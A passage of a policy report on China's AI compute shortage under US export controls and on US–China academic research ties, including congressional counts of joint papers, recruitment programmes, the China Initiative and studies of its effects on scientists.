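Smuggling explains much of the difference. If five million H100s are a quarter of the world's total, the world had about 20 million and China's 5% was a little over one million. That count excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of about 660,000 smuggled chips raises China's share to between 8 and 9%.

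Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much higher figure for China's share in September 2026. He said China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, and that China's share would reach 30% by 2030 (Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures are for computing capacity in general, which probably includes ordinary servers that are of little use for training AI models. On that measure the United States has about twice as much as China, compared with seven times as much AI compute.

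A sevenfold deficit would put China about ten months behind under the simple lag formula, if effective compute grows 12-fold a year and both countries use it the same way. Most measured lags are somewhat shorter, as one would expect if Chinese developers save time by copying or concentrate their chips on fewer models.

The deficit is even greater at the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses only Ascend chips and has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI).

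### What developers say and what they have trained

Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power for years. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

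Liang gave more detail in a private meeting with investors in July 2026, according to a leaked transcript. DeepSeek had reportedly received about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips (Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). If they were all Ascend 950s, they had the rated computing power of about 8,000 H100s, a tenth of what Horinger holds. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This is stronger evidence than the developers' complaints, because a seller has little to gain from telling customers they will have to wait.

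In testimony to the US House select committee on China, Kyle Chan blamed both export controls and limited capital for China's shortage of computing power. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Some Chinese laboratories would therefore buy less compute than their American rivals even if the United States lifted every export control.

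Rated power also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches three to five Ascends when running a finished model but eight to ten when training one. Training depends more on raw arithmetic, and one slow or faulty chip can delay all the others. Huawei's software makes training harder still. DeepSeek once tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia (Epoch AI).

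The best evidence that Chinese chips can train a very large model comes from the delivery company Meituan. It says that it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and more than 35 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

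6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

Cunningham calculates that the run would take about 33 days on 50,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That description fits the 910B and rules out Huawei's newer models. The account is technically consistent, but outsiders cannot verify it.

Independent tests place LongCat 2.0 below the frontier, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. DeepSeek's V4 is much closer to the frontier, and Reuters reported that some of its training ran on Ascend chips. But neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said that the first and most expensive stage of training did. There is no public evidence yet that any Chinese model near the American frontier was trained only on Chinese chips.

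China could probably train a leading model on its own chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s. Developing the model would also take many experiments, so a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 such chips for much of a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for a handful of such projects if the chips were used for nothing else, but Chinese companies also need them to serve their customers. The shortage therefore limits how many leading models China can develop and how widely it can use them more than its ability to build one.

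### Low output and a protected market

CSIS argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's adoption of its own chips and machines. For decades Beijing had urged companies to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were better. Made in China 2025 aimed for domestic suppliers to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips of all kinds by 2025, but they met only about 30%. Once buyers feared losing access to foreign products, they had their own reason to buy Chinese ones.

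IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Huawei cannot meet demand because export controls on chipmaking equipment prevent it from producing chips at scale, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic chips anyway.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different controls. The ban on selling advanced AI chips to China gave Huawei customers, while the controls on equipment and HBM limited how many chips it could make for them. If Huawei already sells every chip it makes, extra customers cannot increase its output in the same year.

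HBM gives the clearest evidence that the supply controls matter. Before the ban took effect, Chinese companies bought enough foreign HBM for one to two million Ascend chips, much of it in a few months. In 2026 Chinese memory makers will supply enough for 240,000. The earlier purchases exaggerate normal demand because buyers were rushing to beat a deadline. HBM is also scarce worldwide, and Nvidia takes about half of it. In an open market Huawei might not have got all it wanted, but it would surely have got more than it can now.

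Chinese chipmakers may still benefit later from the customers they have gained. Companies that would have used Nvidia's chips now find faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei can use what they learn to improve it. Steady demand also helps Huawei's suppliers raise money. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company (Cunningham). Some of that enthusiasm comes from a worldwide memory shortage rather than the export controls.

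For the next few years, China loses more computing power from missing foreign chips than it gains from making its own. CFR calculates that three million H200s, if the United States sold them to China in 2026, would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would provide more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so China would have more computing power even if the imports replaced all of Huawei's sales. However, Beijing has held up H200 purchases, so Washington is no longer solely responsible for the shortage.

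The balance could change by 2030 if Chinese memory makers expand as planned. In an optimistic scenario that Epoch AI calls far rougher than its other estimates, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. Nvidia would probably still be far ahead, but China would be making several times the computing power each year that those three million H200s would have supplied.

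## What reaches China through universities

Chinese scientists and engineers also learn American technology directly, often in American laboratories or from people who have worked in them. Most of this learning is lawful, because US export controls largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish.

### What export law leaves open

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American officials and scientists argued over whether to restrict unclassified research that might help the Soviet Union. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article in *Physics Today*, traces the dispute to a 1976 report by a Pentagon advisory board. President Reagan settled it in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

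The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. The government is to leave such research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify it if national security requires control, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189*. President George W. Bush's national security adviser confirmed that the policy remained in effect in the *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (2001).

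The export regulations have a matching exclusion for technology or software that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a laboratory brings in to do the research. Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that it does not cover physical objects either, and that research stops being fundamental if the researchers accept restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons.

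Deemed export rules apply to whatever the exclusion does not cover. A researcher can make a deemed export through a demonstration, a spoken briefing or a site visit, even without handing over a document, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020).

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student joins an American laboratory that is developing a new material for transistors. Her professor teaches her to grow the material using published techniques, and they plan to publish their results. They need no licence, even if the material might one day improve a military chip. She can also take a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very fast chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts teaching in catalogue courses.

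Suppose a company lends the laboratory an advanced etching machine and a confidential manual containing controlled technology. Showing the student the manual would be a deemed export and could require a licence, even if the experiment led to a public paper. Letting her repair the machine could also require one if the work revealed how it was built. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* lists both among the kinds of situation that need checking, but adds that most university research does not involve deemed exports.

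The exclusion applies even to work with universities on the Entity List. An American professor may need a licence to send an instrument to Tianjin University, which is on the list, but not to do publishable research with its staff. The defence act for 2025 has since narrowed this freedom by barring Pentagon-funded research with institutions on a separate Pentagon list, which had 130 names by July 2026, most of them Chinese, according to Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*.

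### Counting papers with defence-linked institutions

The best-known counts of joint research come from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its staff searched for papers that acknowledged American government funding and had at least one co-author at a Chinese institution. The Republican majority's staff published the first count in *CCP on the Quad* (2024), and the committee published two more in 2025, in *Fox in the Henhouse* and *Containment Breach*. The table also includes a count by the navy's criminal investigators, which the 2024 report cites.

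| Count | American funder | Period | Papers with Chinese co-authors | Defence-linked papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | Pentagon | 2014–24 | 8,829 | More than 2,000 |
| Navy investigators | Three military research offices | 2019–24 | About 5,000 | More than 2,500 |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Pentagon | June 2023–June 2025 | About 1,400 | More than 700 |
| *Containment Breach* | Energy Department | June 2023–June 2025 | About 4,350 | About 2,200 |

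The defence-linked share is about half in three of the counts but could be as low as a quarter in the first. The first count and the navy's cover much of the same period, so they probably differ in method or definitions, and the higher share is not evidence that links to the Chinese military have grown. The committee's own figures also vary. *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), the House Select Committee on China's press release for *Fox in the Henhouse*, gives about 800 defence-linked papers instead of "over 700". The $2.5 billion in taxpayer funding it mentions is the value of the American projects involved, not a sum that went to China.

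The committee defines "defence-linked" broadly, to include the armed forces' universities, state-owned arms makers, laboratories with a defence designation, and the security services. It also includes the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities such as Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology that belong to the ministry overseeing the defence industry. The committee reports that these seven spend about half of their research budgets on projects with clear military uses, and that up to half of their doctoral graduates work in the defence sector.

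The broadest part of the definition covers about 60 universities that China's defence-industry agency helps supervise. They include Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious universities, which teach and research nearly every subject. A paper with a Peking University biologist therefore counts as defence-linked, just as one with a missile engineer at Beihang does. The committee justifies this breadth by citing China's policy of fusing civilian and military research, which applies to every research institution. But if that policy makes every Chinese institution a risk, the label is of little use for identifying the most dangerous partnerships.

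In 2019 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched a more finely graded database, the China Defence Universities Tracker. It uses mostly Chinese-language sources to describe each institution's defence work and assess the risk of working with that institution. A university can use it to treat a military academy differently from a civilian university with one defence laboratory.

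The committee concludes that the "vast majority" of the 8,829 papers concern sensitive technologies. But the 16 technology categories in its chart add up to exactly 8,829, so it put every paper into one of them. The largest are advanced materials (2,194 papers) and biology and biotechnology (1,759). Hypersonics, directed energy, and nuclear and high-energy physics, which the committee singles out as directly relevant to weapons, account for 121 papers, or 1.4%. A single paper on a sensitive enough subject could matter a great deal, but the total gives little indication of how many such papers there are.

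Joint work has also become less common. The number of Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors peaked in 2018 and had fallen by more than half by 2024, according to *Congressman proposes a sweeping ban on Chinese research collaborations* (2025), which reproduces an article from the journal *Science*. University lobbyists cite the fall as a sign that universities now vet their partners better. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships or risk losing funds. By October all 30 had dealt with the links it objected to, through more than 80 terminations and related steps, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026).

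### Joint institutes in China

Some American universities have set up institutes in China with Chinese partners, and Chinese money pays for most of them. Georgia Tech contributed $28,000 to its institute in Shenzhen, which received more than $8.5 million in start-up funding. By 2018, the city of Shenzhen had provided more than $220 million for the University of California, Berkeley's institute with Tsinghua. These figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), which also identifies nearly 150 partnerships between American universities and defence-linked Chinese institutions.

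The committee opened inquiries into nine institutes, and the American partners closed all but one, Duke University's campus in Kunshan. Georgia Tech denied that its institute had done any research or transferred any technology, and called the committee's claims "unsubstantiated" (Tang, 2024, *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*). It still withdrew, because the Commerce Department's accusation that Tianjin University had stolen trade secrets made the partnership "no longer tenable". Berkeley replied that its professors did only open research, but admitted that it did not oversee projects at the institute that involved none of its staff.

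Berkeley's admission is a better reason to close an institute than the sums of money involved. If a university puts its name on a laboratory abroad but cannot see what happens there, it cannot promise that all the work is open. Georgia Tech's defence is more plausible for institutes that mostly teach undergraduates, since students can learn the same material in many countries. Teaching still adds to the supply of engineers, but that effect is much broader than the transfer of a particular technology.

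### Recruitment programmes

China's government has tried for decades to bring back scientists who left, or to use their skills while they stay abroad. The Thousand Talents Plan is the best known of several hundred recruitment programmes run by national, provincial and city governments. The programmes offer salaries, laboratories and research money, and often let a scientist keep a foreign job. The Chinese government reported recruiting more than 60,000 overseas experts between 2008 and 2016.

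The programmes range from ordinary recruitment to arrangements that invite abuse. Shanghai's Pujiang programme pays for research, equipment and new companies to attract overseas experts, as many governments do. The risk is greater when a professor secretly holds two jobs, because the Chinese employer may have a claim on work that American taxpayers funded. In October 2026 the House Select Committee on China released more than 700 pages of records from investigators at the National Science Foundation, which finances much American university research. The committee's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) describes cases involving undisclosed Chinese posts, salaries and programme memberships.

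Such records can prove that a scientist misled a funding agency, but they seldom show what China learned. Suspicions of concealment are also sometimes wrong. Haifan Lin, a cell biologist at Yale, lost access to federal health research money for two years over a post at ShanghaiTech University before he was cleared.

The committee's 2024 report examines six researchers who received American grants and later helped Chinese institutions. At least five had joined recruitment programmes. One, an AI professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), received at least $30 million in federal grants over three decades. He returned to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute has hired more than 30 leading scientists educated in the United States and Britain, many of whom had worked in his UCLA group or trained under American government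 programmes.

His move took tacit knowledge to China that no list of joint papers could show, because an experienced team brings such knowledge with it. A ban on co-authorship would not have stopped him from leaving. His institute emphasises learning from small amounts of data, while leading American companies train on enormous amounts, so its work is not a copy of theirs.

Another of the six left Berkeley and founded a laser company in China. Her team filed its first patents through the University of California, and the company filed later ones itself. Chinese media describe the company's laser as the first of its kind developed and made in China. This is among the committee's stronger cases, because the American research, the Chinese patents and the product all concern the same technology.

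The most alarming case is weaker than it sounds. A materials scientist with American funding led a Chinese team that made metallic nitrogen, which Chinese media called ten times as powerful as TNT and a possible basis for "fourth-generation nuclear weapons". Splitting one kilogram of uranium releases as much energy as about 17,000 tonnes of TNT, so an explosive ten times as powerful as TNT is still far weaker than a nuclear weapon. Producing metallic nitrogen in quantity would also be much harder than making it in a high-pressure laboratory.

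### Who stays and who returns

Most Chinese scientists who earn American doctorates have historically stayed in the United States. Georgetown's CSET estimated in 2022 that about 90% of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017. AI researchers have followed a similar pattern. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% of the researchers worked there, while 42% worked in the United States.

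By contrast, more than half of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main technical papers had never left China to study or work, according to the summary in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced their careers. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford University research centre where Zegart works, reports that of the 201 people whose careers could be established, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones.

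About a quarter of DeepSeek's authors (24%) had some American tie, and Zegart and Johnston found that 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States. Roughly 9% of all the authors had stayed longer (0.24 × 0.37). American universities therefore did not train most of the people who built DeepSeek's models, and keeping Chinese students out would not have prevented the company's success.

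A few well-trained people can still matter more than their number suggests. In a June 2026 update, Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* found 80 DeepSeek researchers with an American affiliation, most of whom now work in China. The 80 averaged 4,108 citations each, more than any other group in the study. A few heavily cited researchers could account for much of that average, so it does not show that the typical returnee was exceptional.

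Of the DeepSeek researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. This is consistent with CSET's 90%, because the Hoover study started from the staff of a Chinese company. A Chinese student who earned a doctorate at Stanford and then joined OpenAI would appear in CSET's data but not in Hoover's. Thirteen of the DeepSeek researchers had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned. Length of stay did not predict whether they would leave, although 13 people are too few to establish a pattern.

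### What American research gains

If nine in ten Chinese doctoral graduates stay, the United States gains skilled researchers whose schooling and first degrees China often paid for. They also do research as students. A count of what Chinese scientists take home leaves out both benefits.

Chinese co-authors contribute ideas, data and equipment as well. A paper on an unusual magnetic state of matter, co-written by the Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson, depended on computing resources from colleagues in China, some of them his former students. Kivelson also travels to conferences in Beijing to hear about experiments he would not otherwise know of. He sees no military use for his work in the foreseeable future and thinks keeping it secret would be "sort of ludicrous".

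The Association of American Universities (2025) and a sister body argued in a letter to Congress that joint research shows Americans where China is already ahead, and that ending it "foists a blindfold on the United States". They quoted Pentagon guidance from August 2025 that the benefits of open research to the department "greatly outweigh" any security gained by controlling it. That guidance is better evidence than the universities' view, because the Pentagon does not depend on Chinese students or partners for income.

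The House committee replies that the exchange is lopsided. Chinese visitors to American universities can use nearly everything their hosts can, while China restricts foreign access to its largest database of academic papers. The committee also cites a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China, 26% of whom had been refused access to archives. Archives matter more to historians than to physicists, so the survey is weak evidence about access to laboratories. The restricted database is stronger evidence, though Chinese scientists publish much of their best work in international journals that Americans can read.

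Which country gains more probably depends on the field. An American co-author may learn more than she teaches in a subject where China leads. China has more to gain when the United States leads and the work is close to a product, as with the laser company.

### Why a joint paper does not prove a transfer

One of the committee's cases is a 2025 paper by researchers at two American universities and two Chinese ones, Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong. It is about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions under uncertainty, which engineers use for drones and also for managing warehouse stock. A US Navy grant for planning the missions of "swarms of autonomous systems" helped pay for the paper. The grant's title shows why the navy was interested, but it isn't evidence that Beihang learned drone technology.

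A list of authors also doesn't show who contributed what. The universities point out in their letter that scientists sometimes become co-authors because they supplied a dataset or a model. In Kivelson's case the Chinese side supplied the computing power. Once a paper is published, any Chinese engineer can read it, whether or not anyone in China helped write it.

The committee is right, in its best answer, that researchers learn a great deal from working together that never appears in their papers. The history of jet engines shows how valuable such tacit knowledge can be. But if the important knowledge is missing from the papers, counting them cannot measure it. A two-year stay in a laboratory that produces one paper might transfer far more knowledge than ten papers written by email.

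Showing that a capability was transferred requires evidence of what the Chinese group could do beforehand, what it learned from the Americans, and what it then made. An alleged transfer from Duke University comes closest to providing it. In 2006 a Duke laboratory with US Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that bent microwaves around an object. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student there, encouraged a collaboration with a laboratory in China, which his professors approved. He allegedly also passed on unpublished research, and Duke lost patent and licensing opportunities. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of related materials, which the committee thinks were probably for the J-20 stealth fighter.

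Even there, nobody outside the programme knows how much Duke's work contributed to the Chinese materials. Twelve years passed between the prototype and the reported production, enough time for Chinese engineers to do much of the work themselves. According to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI*, the Pentagon ordered damage assessments in December 2025 for the cases the committee had raised. Assessments that trace what particular Chinese laboratories learned and used would be far more informative than another count of papers.

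## What happened when the United States restricted academic ties

Since 2018 the United States has prosecuted scientists for hiding Chinese posts, refused visas to graduates of military-linked Chinese universities, and cut off research money for some partnerships. Studies of the following years found that scientists in both countries published almost as many papers as before, but their papers received fewer citations. Nobody has measured how much technology the restrictions kept from reaching China.

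### The measures and what is in force

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Three months earlier, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had asked universities to look for foreign funding that their scientists had not disclosed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that these inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that 90% of the inquiries concerned money or activities in China. Some of the scientists lost grants or jobs without facing a criminal charge.

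A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology. It exempts undergraduates and people in fields that officials consider irrelevant to that policy. The US government revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation in the first few months. It has never published a full list of the institutions, so applicants may not know whether an old degree disqualifies them.

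In January 2021 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), and President Biden kept it. The memorandum requires federal agencies to ask grant applicants about their foreign posts and funding in a standard way. It also requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run a security programme covering training, computer systems and foreign travel. A 1986 law requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year, but lets them keep the money. In July 2026 the State Department began a crackdown on universities that accept money from organisations on US watch lists, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*.

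The second Trump administration's visa policy has been less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump said that Chinese students could keep coming as part of a trade deal. In July 2026 the government limited all foreign students' stays to four years. *Indian, Chinese students look beyond US as Trump tightens student visa rules* (General, 2026) reports that, from 15 September, doctoral students who need longer must get approval from the immigration service. Most will need it, because American doctorates in science usually take more than four years.

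Research funders have moved towards outright bans. The US National Science Foundation used to judge partnerships with flagged Chinese institutions case by case, but will now refuse to fund any work with institutions on the government's restricted lists or with their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). The Pentagon already had a similar ban and has extended its list to some of China's most prominent universities, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (China Daily, 2026).

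| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China Initiative | Scientists and companies suspected of theft or hidden ties | Ended in February 2022 |
| Visa proclamation | Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion | In force until a president ends it |
| NSPM-33 | Grant applicants and large research universities | In force |
| Foreign gift law | Universities with large foreign gifts or contracts | In force |
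| Pentagon funding ban | Scientists who work with listed institutions | In force, with a longer list |
| National Science Foundation ban | Scientists who work with listed institutions | Announced in July 2026 |
| Four-year visa limit | Foreign students from every country | Start date of 15 September 2026 |

Congress may add to these rules through the annual defence act, as it did for 2025. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the 2027 act (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

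### How the China Initiative's cases ended

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative, so counts differ. *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases by late 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and 23 mainly accused researchers of hiding Chinese ties. Of the 148 individual defendants, 40 had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Some of the others were in China, and many cases were still open.

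A Bloomberg analysis of 50 indictments, published by the South China Morning Post, found that 38% charged academics with fraud for failing to disclose links to Chinese universities. Prosecutors accused none of these academics of spying and had already dropped almost half of the cases. Another 20% alleged economic espionage, and most of those cases were unresolved.

Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists in all, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. By November 2020 the government had won convictions in only three academic cases, none for economic espionage (ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*). In July 2021 it dropped five cases against Chinese researchers over two days. That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee accused of hiding a Chinese post from NASA, according to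 the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department. In December 2021 a jury found him guilty of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences, including failing to report income from Wuhan University of Technology. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. In 2025 he joined a graduate school in Shenzhen, which gave China far more access to his expertise than his part-time post in Wuhan had.

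The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. Inkstick's *An Elegy for the Justice Department's China Initiative* argues that failing to disclose foreign ties should not lead to criminal charges unless the person also stole secrets or sensitive data.

### What Chinese researchers lost

Four studies use difference-in-differences to estimate how American pressure affected scientists. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China. Jia and colleagues study American life scientists, and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers American science and engineering more widely. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers both countries and also examines where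 students went.

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 Chinese researchers with American co-authors and no European ones | 17,858 with European co-authors and no American ones | Citations down 6% |
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American life scientists with Chinese co-authors | 78,086 with other foreign co-authors | Citations down 10% |
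| Li and colleagues | 6,926 American scientists with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 with other foreign co-authors | Federal funding down 17.5% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Graduate students of Chinese descent | Other graduate students | Enrolment in American doctorates down 15% |

None of these estimates isolates the effect of any single measure, because the NIH inquiries, the China Initiative and growing hostility between the two governments came too close together.

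The Chinese researchers in Aghion and colleagues' study published only about 1% fewer papers, but 9% fewer in the most-cited journals. They replaced the American partners they lost with researchers in other countries who had weaker publication records. The most productive third of researchers lost about 13% of their citations, compared with 6% for the middle third.

The losses also depended on the American partner's role. In many sciences, the last author on a paper is the senior scientist who directs the work and provides the laboratory. Chinese researchers whose American partners were mostly last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals. Those whose partners were mostly middle authors, who usually play a supporting role, lost little. This pattern is consistent with senior Americans passing on tacit knowledge, but their equipment, money or reputation could also explain it.

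Aghion and colleagues estimate that China as a whole lost about 4% of all its papers and 20% of those in top journals. They measured American involvement by the share of a paper's authors who worked in the United States, which fell in top journals from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021. The researchers in their sample had lost about four times as much output as the fall in the American share alone would imply, because losing one partner could end a whole project. Multiplying the five-point fall by four gives the 20% estimate for top journals.

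The 20% figure is probably too high, because it is based on applying a ratio from researchers who depended heavily on Americans to everyone else. It also includes any fall caused by China closing its borders during the pandemic, although the share of European co-authors did not fall, which is evidence against a large pandemic effect. A similar study by Li and Wang, cited by Aghion and colleagues, found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese researchers.

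Chinese scientists also cited American work less after 2016. Using British papers as the comparison, Flynn and colleagues found that the share of Chinese scientists' references to American papers fell by 4 to 7%, and by 10 to 12% for recent papers. American scientists did not cite Chinese papers less. Chinese researchers who had relied on American papers kept publishing as much as those who had relied on British ones. They may have found other sources, or kept reading American papers but cited them less.

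### How scientists in America responded

Jia and colleagues found that American scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer papers in the main medical database and that their citations fell by about 10%. The citation figure partly depends on adjusting for ethnicity and for the fact that these scientists were already much more productive than the comparison group. Without those adjustments, the fall would be about 17%. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

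Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how the losses arose. Several had depended on laboratories and machines in China or had recruited students through their partners there. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them nearly had to close their laboratory. Others had never been under investigation but avoided new Chinese projects because a mistake on a disclosure form could bring scrutiny. Joint work with other countries did not make up for the loss.

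Many scientists changed topic. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's old and new papers. Those who switched lost less federal money on average, but the benefit went mainly to senior scientists and those not of Asian descent. In fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, changing topic was associated with even larger losses. Gang Chen, an MIT professor whose prosecution the government abandoned in 2022, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Such moves deprive the United States of expertise in fields it is trying to protect.

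Some of these scientists stopped applying for grants, so the fall in their funding does not prove that agencies turned against them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes this using a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

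The Committee of 100's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), a broader survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities, also found fear, though fewer scientists had acted on it. Among the scientists of Chinese descent, 51% reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12% of those of other descent. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had cut short a collaboration there.

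By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese partners in Li and colleagues' study had stopped publishing altogether, compared with 5% of the comparison group. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the rate at which US-based scientists of Chinese descent stopped publishing rose by 7%.

Other scientists left the United States. Jia and colleagues found signs that scientists with Chinese partners became more likely to move abroad, but too few moved to affect the productivity results. According to a Stanford summary of Xie and colleagues' work, departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and Chinese universities were becoming more attractive anyway.

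### Which country lost more

China probably lost more research than the United States did. In 2018, according to Aghion and colleagues, about 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans and 99,000 Americans with Chinese researchers. China had about 50% more output at risk, because joint papers usually had more Chinese authors than American. Jia and colleagues also found that the hardest-hit fields grew more slowly in both countries, and that this association was stronger in China.

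Flynn and colleagues also found that students of Chinese descent who did come to the United States were 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Combined with the 15% fall in enrolment between 2016 and 2019, this would cut the number who come for a doctorate and stay by about 18% (0.85 × 0.96 = 0.82). Most Chinese citizens with American doctorates have historically stayed, so each student who went elsewhere was probably a loss to the American workforce.

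Those students became more likely to choose other English-speaking countries, so not all of them went to China. The effect extended to students of Chinese descent who were not from China. The fall began before the China Initiative and the visa proclamation, so neither can have caused all of it.

### Why nobody knows what the restrictions prevented

The studies measure papers and citations, but most of the research they count has little military or commercial value. If American pressure ended 1,000 collaborations, ten of which would have given a Chinese laboratory something useful for weapons or chips, the studies would count the lost papers from all 1,000 but could not identify those ten. They do not separate partnerships with defence laboratories from the rest, and the study by Jia and colleagues covers only life scientists, whose work seldom has uses in chips or weapons.

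Researchers could come closer by linking lost partnerships to later patents and products, which Aghion and colleagues suggest as future work. Evidence from companies gives some reason to expect an effect. Cao and colleagues found that among Chinese firms on the Entity List, patenting fell mainly at those that had worked with American inventors. But companies patent to sell products, and university scientists often do not, so the result may not apply to universities.

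The visa proclamation is the measure aimed most directly at military transfer, and its effect is even less clear. Flynn and colleagues' enrolment figures end in 2019, the year before the proclamation took effect. A student it keeps out of an American laboratory might learn the same technique in Britain, or at home from a colleague who trained in America. To measure what it prevented, researchers would have to follow refused applicants and compare their later work with that of similar students who got in. The bans and visa limits of 2026 are too new to study.

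### Whether to restrict widely or narrowly

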